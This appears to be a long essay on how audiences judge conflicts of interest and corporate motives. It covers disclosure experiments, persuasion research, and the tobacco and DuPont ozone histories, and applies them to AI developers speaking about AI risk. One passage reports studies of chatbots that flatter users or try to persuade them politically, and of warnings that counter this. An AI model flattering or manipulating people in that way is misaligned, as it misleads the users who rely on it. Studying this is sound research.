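A company can also do research jointly with organisations that people trust more. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested this with the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, a US government agency) and the Union of Concerned Scientists (a non-profit group). Alone or together, the four can form 15 different research teams. The researchers recruited 526 Americans online and told each about one team that planned to study whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. Participants rated how fairly the team would conduct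 the research, from 1 to 7. They also said whether they would rely on the results and whether the government should pay attention to them.

Including Kellogg's lowered the fairness rating by 0.92 points, while including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.41. The university raised it by 0.21, which was too little to distinguish from chance, and the government agency made no difference. In a second experiment, 627 people judged research on genetically modified grain. Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.73 points and the non-profit raised it by 0.27. Neither the university nor the government agency had a reliable effect.

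Adding a non-profit partner made up for less than half of the drop in ratings caused by Kellogg's involvement. Adding one also raised the ratings of teams without Kellogg's by a similar amount, so participants may just have liked the group rather than seen it as a check on the company. In the trans fats experiment, Kellogg's scored 3.6 alone and 4.6 with all three partners, but the university and the non-profit scored 5.5 without it. People who thought a team was less fair were also less willing to use its results.

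Participants in these two experiments judged a plan rather than a finding, and they knew little about it except the partners' names. Besley and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't say who the partners were, so the results cover only people who had noticed the company. In a third study, 222 people explained their views in their own words. Of those who read about a team that included Kellogg's, 77% made a negative comment, compared with 28% of the others. Many of the critics said the company had a stake in the result.

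### Experiments that found no discount

*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) tested a less conspicuous disclosure. Dutch psychiatrists each received an email with one abstract about vinquerine, an invented antipsychotic drug. In half of the versions, the second author was a consultant to a fictional drug company, and a line at the bottom disclosed that the company had funded the study. The 393 psychiatrists in the analysis rated the study's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it. The data are compatible with a drop of up to about half a point, but not with a large one.

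Later in the survey, the psychiatrists gave an average score of 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results, and 6.9 to the statement that its funding makes results less valid. They apparently didn't apply these general beliefs to the abstract they had just read.

The psychiatrists did react to the outcome of the trial. They rated a result in favour of the new drug 0.81 points less credible than an unfavourable one, whoever had paid. They showed no sign of considering the outcome and the funder together. A careful reader would have doubted the company's favourable results most and given extra weight to its unfavourable ones, because those went against its interests.

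French general practitioners reacted similarly to abstracts of 75 real trials, all of which had industry funding and favoured the treatment under test. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) showed each of 354 doctors one abstract. Average confidence in the conclusions was 3.6 out of 10 when the abstract disclosed nothing, 3.8 when it disclosed the funder, and 3.2 when it also disclosed the authors' financial ties. The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect, so the lower score for disclosed ties could reflect a modest loss of confidence or chance.

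The most realistic test took place at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 2014 and 2018. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) sent the authors' conflict-of-interest statements to some of each paper's reviewers but not to the rest. None of the reviewers received the authors' names. When a paper had a conflict, reviewers who received the statement rated the paper slightly higher on average (2.96 out of 5) than those who did not (2.85). The data are compatible with a drop from disclosure of at most 0.05 points, and the journal's editors had typically said it would take a difference of 0.4 to change their decision.

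Most of the reviewers who received the statements remembered seeing them, and they strongly believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it. Only 115 of the 525 papers with conflicts had commercial funding, and many of the others had grants from governments, universities or non-profits, which few readers would hold against them. For the commercially funded papers alone, the two groups' scores were again almost identical, though with the smaller sample, a drop of about a quarter of a point can't be ruled out.

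Disclosure can affect real decisions. Barrios and colleagues describe a study by Leuz and others of a database of research selected as important for family doctors. Disclosing an author's conflict of interest made a paper 7% to 16.5% less likely to enter the database. This effect is much smaller than most of the hypothetical experiments suggest.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Who judged the research | How they learned of the conflict | Effect on ratings |
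|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | US internists | In three abstracts, knowing the study was about funding | Lower |
| Lacasse and Leo | US hospital clinicians | In detail, before the findings | Much lower |
| Barrios and colleagues | Economists and the US public | From a statement they had to react to | Lower |
| Besley and colleagues | US public | From the names of the partners | Lower |
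| Tijdink and colleagues | Dutch psychiatrists | At the bottom of one abstract | None found |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | French general practitioners | After the conclusions of one abstract | None found |
| John and colleagues | Expert reviewers | In a separate email | None found |

The audience alone does not explain the split, because doctors appear on both sides. Expertise may still reduce the loss of trust, as it did among the economists.

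The prominence of the disclosure fits the results better. John and colleagues suggest that experiments exaggerate how much people discount industry-funded research when participants compare several abstracts with different funders, and when clinicians know they are expected to distrust industry. They cite an earlier study that showed each doctor only one abstract and also found no effect. But noticing a conflict is evidently not enough to make people discount the research, since most of the journal's reviewers did notice. People seem to discount more when the task makes the conflict the main thing to think about.

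Lacasse and Leo describe an older experiment that fits this explanation less well. Readers of the medical journal *BMJ* received an article on shingles and found it less believable if the authors were employees of a drug company. Employment is a closer tie than a grant, and AI developers' own safety researchers are employees. Yet most of the French abstracts also came from trials with company employees among the authors, and disclosing this had no clear effect.

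Readers who have time to study a whole paper and judge its methods may also rely less on the funder's name, which could explain why the journal's reviewers ignored it. But the Dutch psychiatrists ignored the funder after reading only an abstract, and Kesselheim's doctors discounted company-funded trials even when they recognised them as rigorous. None of these experiments randomly varied both how prominently the funder was named and how long people had to read, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

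Readers who don't discount company-funded research may be wrong. Barrios and colleagues combined medical reviews published between 1998 and 2023 and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times more likely to report significant results that benefited the sponsor. The gap was very large among observational studies but much smaller among randomised trials. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may sponsor research on products they already expect to succeed. Readers can judge a study more accurately by considering its type as well as its funder.

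### How disclosure can backfire

An adviser who discloses a conflict of interest can also change the advice, whereas the text of a medical abstract stays the same whether or not a disclosure appears beneath it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from a better-informed adviser who might gain from a high estimate. Participants didn't discount the biased advice as much as they should have, even when they knew about the conflict, and disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more.

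Suppose a jar holds $15. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $18 and the listener guesses $17. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $23, and the listener, now suspicious, takes off $4 and guesses $19. The listener trusts the adviser less but ends up further from the truth. (These figures are invented.)

Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice. They may also feel morally free to exaggerate because they have warned the listener. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

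People have difficulty ignoring a number they have heard. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, which includes the 2005 study, describes an experiment in which people calculated a date from their own telephone number and then guessed the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. The meaningless date strongly influenced their guesses. Disclosure might even increase trust. A patient who hears that a drug's manufacturer funds the doctor's research may conclude that the doctor is unusually honest or knows the drug well.

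Experiments disagree about how often disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Outside the laboratory, bias is often unintentional, and listeners who look only for lies will underestimate it. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, which might have restrained them. They still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and added that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

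### Trusting a source less and being persuaded less

Rated credibility is how trustworthy and knowledgeable people say a source is. Persuasion is how much the source's message changes what they believe or do. A legislator might call a company untrustworthy and still be more worried about AI after hearing its testimony.

Most of the funding experiments measured ratings. Kesselheim and colleagues came closer to measuring persuasion by asking about prescribing, although the participants could not actually prescribe the drugs. These experiments also provide little evidence on whether the effect of a source fades over time, as it did in Hovland and Weiss's 1951 study.

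Two experiments with AI chatbots show how much people's ratings of a source can differ from its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. It did not reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship, though the estimates leave room for a small effect on how right they felt.

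*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which a chatbot tried to change people's views on housing policy or another political topic. A short warning that such systems may have motives other than accuracy, and may present only one side, reduced the change in attitudes by about half. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for gave no detectable extra protection.

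The two results are compatible. The flattering chatbot influenced how people saw themselves, while the political one argued about public questions, which is closer to policy advice. Ibrahim and colleagues also warned people about a tendency to agree, whereas Orchinik and Rand warned them about a possible motive to persuade. Neither team tested a company arguing for a law that would affect its profits.

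### From medical trials to technology policy

Conspicuous company involvement probably reduces trust in research in AI policy too. An AI developer puts its name on the front of its safety research, so legislators don't have to look for the funder at the bottom of the page. In this respect they are more like the people who read about Kellogg's than the Dutch psychiatrists. Legislators also have less training in judging the research than doctors do, and they often can't find an independent test of the same unreleased model.

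It is less clear which way they would adjust, because an AI company, unlike a drug company, may gain from making its product look dangerous. Legislators also hear rival companies, campaigners and their own staff respond to what a company says, and most of these experiments left out such responses. The percentages from medicine and economics are therefore poor estimates of how much credibility an AI company loses.

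None of these experiments varied who made a claim about AI risk. A direct test would show people the same warning about a model and attribute it at random to the developer, a university or a government institute. It would measure their trust in the source and, separately, any change in their view of the model's danger or their support for a proposed rule. Some participants would need to read a reassuring finding instead. Otherwise, a low trust rating for the developer could mean either that people suspect it of exaggerating danger or that they distrust whatever it says.

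## How do people judge a company's motives?

People can't observe a company's motives, so they infer them from what it does, what reasons it gives and what they think it has to gain. When an AI developer warns about its own model, a listener may think that the danger is real, that the company wants attention for a powerful product, or that it wants rules that would slow its rivals.

Harold Kelley, who had worked with Hovland on credibility, later studied how people choose between such explanations. His work from around 1970 became central to attribution theory, the psychology of how people explain behaviour. Kelley's discounting principle holds that people have less confidence in one cause of an act when they can see another plausible cause. If a company profits from issuing a warning, people have a second explanation for the warning and treat it as weaker evidence of danger. Under his augmentation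 principle, if the company had good reason to keep quiet but issued the warning anyway, people conclude that its reason for speaking must have been strong.

A company's financial interest in a law is a reason to discount its stated worries, but not to dismiss them entirely. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of every 100 companies are sincerely worried about a technology, that 30 would profit from a law restricting it, and that the two are unrelated. Nine companies would then be in both groups. If every company in either group supports the law and no others do, it has 51 supporters, and one picked at random has a 59% chance of being worried. If a listener learns that this supporter would profit, the chance falls to 30%, because 9 of the 30 companies that would profit are also worried.

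Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006), in *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Activities*, review earlier research showing that people usually take behaviour at face value and consider several motives only when something makes them suspicious. Good deeds are also weaker evidence of character than bad ones, since social pressure encourages everyone to behave well.

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright explained some of this suspicion in 1994 with their persuasion knowledge model. In their model, people learn over the years how advertisers and salespeople try to influence them, and combine this with what they know about the subject and the speaker. When people recognise a tactic, they interpret it differently, so they may take a shop assistant's compliment as a way to sell a coat. Legislators deal with lobbyists constantly and probably know more about these tactics than most consumers.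 That should help them notice a safety report timed to influence a vote, but it may also lead them to see tactics where there are none.

### Statements against interest

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether a disreputable speaker could be persuasive. According to a textbook chapter from Rozenberg Quarterly, a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement but had little success when he argued for leniency, which would have suited him. Students had no reason to think well of him, but they couldn't explain his support for tougher courts by self-interest.

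Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken showed in 1978 that listeners can suspect a speaker in two separate ways. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment, in which students read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the overhaul. Some students learned whether he had past ties to industry or to environmental interests. Others learned whether his audience consisted of the company's workers or of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism.

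A lawyer with an environmental past might honestly hold a one-sided view, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. A lawyer addressing environmentalists might tell them what they wanted to hear, which the researchers called a reporting bias. Students thought the lawyer with the environmental past was sincere, but he persuaded them less than one with an industry past. They found the lawyer addressing environmentalists both insincere and unpersuasive.

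Both suspicions, dishonesty and bias, apply to AI companies. An executive may exaggerate in public to sell a product or win a favourable law. Researchers who joined a developer because they already feared AI, or whose savings are in its shares, may report their beliefs honestly but still interpret the evidence in a biased way. Proof that Amodei means what he says would therefore rule out dishonesty but not bias. The researcher Laura Wallace, whose experiments also separate the two, gave Courthouse News the example of a grandmother whom people consider honest but don't believe when she calls her grandson the best footballer around.

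In Wood's own experiment, 288 women students read an interview with an invented student, Jim, who disagreed with them about restricting pornography on campus. When Jim's position went against his earlier views on free speech, readers thought he was less biased and more influenced by facts, though no more sincere. Wood concluded that this also made him more persuasive, but the evidence for that is weak. The overall difference in opinion change fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one sentence in her results describes the difference as going in the opposite direction.

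The students also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position was unexpected. Wood suggested that they had already decided he was unbiased and saw less need to study what he said. Eagly and Chaiken had earlier found the reverse with topics that mattered more to students, such as their job prospects. If Wood's explanation holds for busy legislators, they could check the details less closely when a company appears to speak against its own interest, which is when a hidden advantage would be easiest to miss.

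### Companies that profit from doing good

Most corporate good deeds don't go against the company's interest. Yoon and her colleagues studied what happens when a company with a bad reputation supports a good cause. In one experiment, 128 students read about a fictitious Belgian tobacco company that donated to either cancer organisations or environmental ones. The students learned of the donations from either the company's advertising or an independent monitor of corporate conduct. A control group read about the company but not the donations. A second experiment, with 124 students, used the oil company Exxon, so the environment was now the closely related cause and cancer the unrelated one. A newspaper article replaced the monitor as the neutral source.

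The table shows the average rating of each company, from 1 (very unfavourable) to 7 (very favourable).

| What students read | Tobacco company | Exxon |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing about donations | 3.27 | 3.24 |
| Related cause, from an advertisement | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| Related cause, from a neutral source | 3.45 | 3.12 |
| Unrelated cause, from an advertisement | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| Unrelated cause, from a neutral source | 4.38 | 5.13 |

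When a company advertised its gift to a cause that its own business harmed, students thought worse of it than if they had never heard about the gift. The company's image reliably improved only when the gift went to an unrelated cause and someone else reported it. *A Study on the Interaction between Corporate Reputation and Negativity Framing* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2016) also concluded that companies with poor reputations do better when they support causes less related to their business.

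Students in every group were almost certain that the company wanted to improve its image, rating this motive about 6.6 out of 7. Their views varied on whether it also cared about the cause. Their belief about the image motive didn't determine how they rated the company. They doubted the company's reasons but not that it had donated, since they found the information about the gifts equally believable whatever the source.

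Pam Ellen, Deborah Webb and Lois Mohr found a similar tolerance in 2006. Most consumers in their research attributed mixed motives to companies that supported good causes. They distinguished strategic motives, such as winning customers, from egoistic ones, such as exploiting a cause for the company's own benefit. Van Prooijen, Bartels and Meester note in *Communicated and attributed motives for sustainability initiatives in the energy industry* that consumers tend to accept strategic motives as a normal part of business but disapprove of egoistic ones. By this reasoning, an AI developer can probably withstand the suspicion that its safety research helps it win cautious customers, but the suspicion that it uses public fear to shut out competitors should do more damage.

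AI safety is also the cause most closely related to an AI developer's business. A critic can say that if the developer really cared, it would change what it sells, which is what Yoon and colleagues expected people to think of the tobacco company. But the comparison with charity is imperfect. A tobacco company can give its money to forests instead, whereas an AI developer that stopped talking about AI risk would withhold the expertise that makes its advice valuable. The students were also judging donations, not proposals for laws, and the researchers deliberately made the companies' situations starkly different.

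### Does it help to admit a business motive?

A company could try to avoid suspicion by saying openly that it expects to benefit. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier tested this in *When Is Honesty The Best Policy?* (2003), which proposed that a selfish motive harms a company's image only when it conflicts with the motive the company claims.

In *Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003), 160 students read about unnamed companies that sold baby food, software, sports clothing or health insurance. The software company, for instance, encouraged its employees to tutor people in computer skills and paid them for their time. In one version, the company said only that it hoped to relieve a social problem, while in another it added that it hoped to expand the market for its software.

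When the self-interest was easy to see, companies that didn't mention it got lower ratings, while those that admitted it seemed to lose nothing. Grier told MIT Sloan Management Review, in *The Perception of Deception*, that consumers objected to the apparent deception rather than the tactic. But students who hadn't noticed the self-interest gave lower ratings to companies that pointed it out.

Van Prooijen and her colleagues found that admitting a financial motive could hurt even an oil company, whose commercial interest is obvious. They showed 117 people in the Netherlands a web page on which a fictitious oil company explained why it was cutting its emissions. Every version of the page mentioned concern for the environment. Adding that the cuts would save money lowered the company's sincerity rating from 3.89 to 3.53 out of 7 and raised the belief that it was exploiting environmental problems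 from 4.08 to 4.63.

Some versions mentioned that the law was becoming stricter, which also made the company seem less sincere but not more selfish. An AI developer that publishes a safety framework because California requires one might likewise get little credit for its values but attract little suspicion.

Van Prooijen and colleagues suspect that admitting a financial motive helps mainly when people are already looking for a hidden one. They note that citing financial motives had helped companies explain carbon capture, a new and disputed technology, but not wind power, which people already liked. Their own experiment didn't test this explanation. In 2020, Matthew Amengual and Evan Apfelbaum reached a compatible conclusion about workplaces. According to a summary by BU Questrom, Apfelbaum's business school, acknowledging a benefit to the organisation's profits motivates people more than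 citing environmental ideals they don't think are genuine.

People who follow AI policy usually look for hidden motives, so a developer probably loses little by admitting that it earns money from AI. But that admission tells them almost nothing new. A more useful disclosure would identify which clauses of a bill would help the company and by how much, because a legislator might otherwise miss those benefits.

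### What makes motives legible

A company's motives are easier to judge when it admits its interest, because the audience knows which way to correct for bias. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979), people judged the value of used cars using estimates from the buyer's friends, the seller's friends or neutral parties. A seller's friend who knows about engines is still worth asking, since the listener can lower the estimate to allow for bias. This is harder when the listener doesn't know whose friend gave the estimate.

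Companies are also more believable when they say the same thing to different audiences. In the river experiment, the lawyer was more believable when he made his environmental speech to workers whose jobs it threatened. An AI developer is in a similar position when it tells investors about the same dangers it describes to Congress. Leicht considers it ruinous in a partisan climate for a company to play different roles in different settings, because this invites mistrust of everything it says afterwards. A company may have good reason to stress different facts to different listeners, but people who compare the versions can't easily tell whether it is being evasive.

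A company with a bad reputation can improve its image by spending much more on a cause than on publicising its support. In a third experiment by Yoon and colleagues, which involved 139 students, some read that a tobacco company had given $18.3 million to cancer organisations and spent $2.1 million on advertising its support. They rated the company 4.17, compared with 3.27 among students who knew nothing of the gifts. When the two sums were reversed, the rating fell to 1.63. Students liked a maker of nicotine patches much better to begin with, but its rating also fell, from 5.65 to 4.21, when it spent more on publicity than on the cause.

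These students saw both sums side by side, with tables ranking the company against others. Outsiders rarely get a comparison this clear for AI developers. For example, they may learn that a company delayed a model without learning how much the delay cost.

The audience also needs a record that it can check against the company's words. In 2009 Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz studied companies whose conduct contradicted their statements about social responsibility. People thought a company was more hypocritical if it made the statement before the bad conduct than if it made the statement afterward. People can take a later statement as a promise to improve.

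A company that makes early commitments can later be accused of hypocrisy for breaking them, which puts it at a disadvantage to a rival that promised nothing. Anthropic probably looks worse for dropping its unilateral commitments to slow or stop AI development than if it had never made them, even to people who would have preferred some commitment to none. An accurate accusation of hypocrisy shows that a company departed from its own standard, but not that it behaved worse than its competitors.

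People can use a company's past statements to judge its motives only if they remember who made them. In 13 experiments with 7,510 participants, Mirny and Spiller (2025), in *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts*, found that people were better at remembering who had expressed an opinion than who had stated a fact, apparently because opinions reveal more about the speaker. If the same is true of AI policy, legislators may remember which developer wanted a certain law better than which developer published a certain test result. The experiments didn't measure trust, so they don't show whether this would help or harm the company.

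### Is an openly selfish company easier to believe?

A legible motive need not be a pure one. Suppose two companies report the danger of a technology on a scale from 0 to 10. The openly selfish one always adds 2 points. The other has mixed motives, so it tells the truth half the time and adds 4 points the other half. Both exaggerate by 2 points on average. A regulator who subtracts 2 from every report will get the selfish company's figures exactly right and the other company's wrong by 2 points every time, even though the second company is honest more often. (This assumes that neither company changes its reports in response to the correction.)

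Some experiments seemed to show that audiences prefer companies that admit to self-interest. In *Sustainability or profitability?*, De Vries, Terwel and colleagues (2015) had people read about an oil company that said it was investing in carbon capture either for the environment or for profit. In the second of three experiments, people suspected greenwashing (pretending to be greener than one is) more when the company claimed the environmental motive (4.96 versus 3.65 on a seven-point scale). The other two experiments gave similar results, but the three had only 157 participants in total.

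*Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited* (Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad, 2024) repeated the second experiment in Norway as part of a study of 516 people. Suspicion of the oil company was almost the same whether it gave the environmental motive (4.30) or the profit motive (4.41). The study also added a construction company and a version in which each company gave both motives, and again found no reliable difference in suspicion. People liked companies that gave only the profit motive about half a point less than those that gave only the environmental motive, and 0.4 points less than those that gave both.

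Nearly half of the Norwegian participants couldn't correctly identify the motive they had read, which would tend to hide a real difference, but leaving them out gave similar results. The disagreement could also reflect the setting, since there was a heated local dispute over carbon capture in the Netherlands when de Vries and colleagues did their research.

Other evidence is mixed. Løhre and colleagues cite experiments by Tamar Makov and George Newman in which people rated environmental projects more negatively if the company also profited from them. But they also cite a study which suggests that moral claims may irritate an audience. In that study, people who refused meat made a worse impression if they said that eating animals was wrong than if they said they disliked the taste.

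The theoretical case for legibility is therefore stronger than the experimental case for open selfishness. But the experiments measured whether people liked a company or suspected it of posing. They did not test whether people are more likely to accept a factual claim from an openly selfish company than from one with mixed motives. That gap is important because a regulator can dislike a company that wants lower costs and still make good use of its cost estimates.

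### How partisanship changes the inference

People judge motives partly by whether they agree with the act. Suppose two legislators each think there is a 50% chance that an AI company is sincere, and the company then endorses a safety bill. One legislator supports the bill and thinks there was an 80% chance that a sincere company would endorse it and a 40% chance that a cynical one would. The other thinks the bill protects large companies and does nothing for safety, so puts those chances at 40% and 80%. The supporter now thinks there is a 67% chance that the company is sincere, and the opponent thinks there is a 33% chance. If the company endorses another bill like it, their estimates become 80% and 20%.

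Both legislators have reasoned correctly from what they believed about the bill, so further endorsements will only make them disagree more. To agree, they would need to see the company do something both consider against its interests, such as accepting a clause that even the opponent agrees would hurt large developers.

People on opposite sides of a dispute can each see the same information as biased against them. In a 1985 experiment, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students television news reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinians in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour.

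Leicht thinks the easiest explanation for Anthropic's distance from the Trump administration is a commitment to principle. He adds that it could be a long-term strategy, since a company that expects a backlash against AI by 2028 might want to avoid looking like one of Trump's allies. The company's sacrifices are visible in either case, but they don't show which explanation is right, because a company with a long-term strategy would make them too.

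Leicht also describes how suspicion can reinforce itself. Political opponents assume that Anthropic publishes its most worrying findings to promote regulation, so they discount them. Anthropic then has a reason to publish even more alarming findings to compensate, which would justify more suspicion. Leicht argues that opponents can easily accuse Anthropic of exaggerating whether or not it does, but he doesn't make that accusation himself.

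Wood's experiment gives some reason to hope that opponents can find an unexpected statement credible. She had predicted that students would dismiss Jim's views as biased when he strongly disagreed with them, whatever his background. Instead, his background affected how biased he seemed both when his position was moderate and when it was extreme. But the students thought the issue was neither important nor unimportant, and they had no party or career at stake in deciding whether to believe him.

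## What happened to companies with mixed roles in earlier policy disputes?

The people in these experiments judged a company from a few paragraphs at most, but legislators who dealt with tobacco, the ozone layer, facial recognition and social media could watch companies for years. In the tobacco and Facebook disputes, outsiders also read the companies' internal documents.

### Tobacco companies and their research committee

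In January 1954 five American cigarette makers placed a joint advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. The companies said they believed their products did not injure health, and promised to fund research on smoking and cooperate with public health authorities. They also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to give grants to scientists. The companies were now selling cigarettes, funding research on the risks and arguing that the risks were unproven. The public knew that the companies paid for the research, but not how closely it served their argument.

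Much of the plan came from John Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, he persuaded the tobacco executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. A 1953 paper in his firm's files described establishing confidence as the industry's only problem.

Tobacco companies mainly argued for delaying restrictions, saying that only further research could settle whether smoking caused disease. Each year of delay let them sell cigarettes for another year without restrictions. In a 1972 internal memo, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's Tobacco Institute, wrote that its strategy over the previous two decades had included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

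A board of scientists advised the council on which projects to fund. But the tobacco companies chose the board, and none of its original members was known to believe that cigarettes caused disease. In a 1989 survey, only one in six funded scientists said their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health. Most of the scientists surveyed thought smoking caused serious illness, but the council never acknowledged that it did. In *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, Brandt (2012) argues that the industry created a scientific controversy by giving academics conflicts of interest.

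It is hard to tell how many people the companies convinced. In a Gallup poll from January 1954, 41% of respondents said smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and by 1999 the figure was 92%. The industry lost the argument slowly. In a 1970 study for the cigarette maker RJ Reynolds, 68% of smokers either agreed that moderate smoking was safe or said they didn't know.

Officials kept working with the tobacco industry after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan a less hazardous cigarette. Its officials assumed that the companies wanted safer products and had expertise the institute lacked. They also knew that the companies would have to make whatever cigarette resulted. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*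 cites a 1989 industry planning document and reports that tobacco companies in Britain promoted voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing that they knew were ineffective. The agreements helped prevent binding rules and gave the companies credibility with ministers.

Internal papers made public in the 1990s showed how much the companies' own scientists had known. In 1953, before the advertisement appeared, Claude Teague, a chemist at RJ Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that they tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Alan Rodgman, another chemist there, wrote in 1962 that much of the company's data remained unpublished because it concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer, or material the company might patent.

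A legal settlement in 1998 dissolved the council. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had lied to the public for more than 50 years and suppressed research, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported. She ruled that the government had failed to prove some accusations, including that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

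Historians disagree about the committee's early work. In *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm*, Forster, Bowden and colleagues found that its reviews of published studies on smoking and health between 1954 and 1964 were reasonably comprehensive, responsive and unbiased. Their finding challenges the view that the committee was only a front, but it doesn't clear the companies, because if their own committee followed the evidence well, they had less excuse for telling smokers that the evidence was weak.

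Accounts also differ on how much the tobacco industry's publicity achieved. A reviewer of Miller's *The Voice of Business*, a history of Hill & Knowlton, praised the book for showing that the firm had limited influence over public opinion. Smokers had other reasons to believe cigarettes were safe, including addiction and habit, so there is much better evidence that the industry intended to mislead them than that it succeeded.

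### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont and other producers responded by funding academic research into the theory. DuPont also lobbied, so it was openly a seller, research funder and advocate at the same time.

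At first DuPont asked Congress to delay regulation for two or three years while scientists investigated. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), it warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people. It also promised to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, sets this promise beside the company chairman's remark to a trade magazine weeks later that the ozone theory was "a science fiction tale".

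Many consumers stopped buying aerosols before the US government banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978. DuPont lost a third of its CFC business as a result, according to Smith (1998), who studied the ethics of the company's strategy. In 1980 DuPont helped found an industry alliance to resist further controls. New estimates then suggested that ozone loss would be much smaller than scientists had feared, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes.

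British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following year, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international agreement to limit emissions. The company still said that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, but argued that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. It added that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years with the necessary incentives.

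DuPont stood to gain from those incentives. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with poor margins, while Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. At five times the price, revenue would double even if customers bought 60% less. Customers would not pay that much while CFCs remained available, so only governments could create the market. Substitutes were also harder to make, which favoured large firms with strong research departments, so DuPont gained from rules that burdened its smaller rivals.

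DuPont's European competitors feared that it had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted to exploit it. Smith found that environmentalists welcomed DuPont's help but doubted its motives, and that its partners in the industry alliance felt betrayed. DuPont also gave different groups different explanations, which made its actual strategy hard to determine.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. In early 1988, a group of US senators asked DuPont to keep its old promise and stop making CFCs. DuPont refused, saying the evidence did not justify such severe cuts. In March, an international scientific panel whose only industry member was McFarland reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

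### Did science or profit move DuPont?

DuPont's managers said that science alone drove the 1988 decision. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already turned towards substitutes in 1986 and that the announcement only sped up the change. If so, the managers may have had little left to discuss about the finances.

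The timing partly supports the company's account. DuPont had much the same commercial interest in substitutes when it refused the senators as when it agreed to stop a few weeks later, and the obvious difference is the new evidence. But DuPont's officials also knew that the panel's findings would bring stricter rules sooner, so a company that cared only about profit might have changed course on the same day.

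DuPont's research spending is similarly ambiguous. If DuPont had supported limits in 1986 mainly because it had a lead in substitutes, one might expect it to have spent heavily on them. Smith found that the division's research on substitutes, as a share of sales, was less than half the company's average until 1988. It rose only after the treaty had been signed and a market was assured. This makes the Europeans' theory of a secret breakthrough less likely, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since a cautious company would wait for the market before investing.

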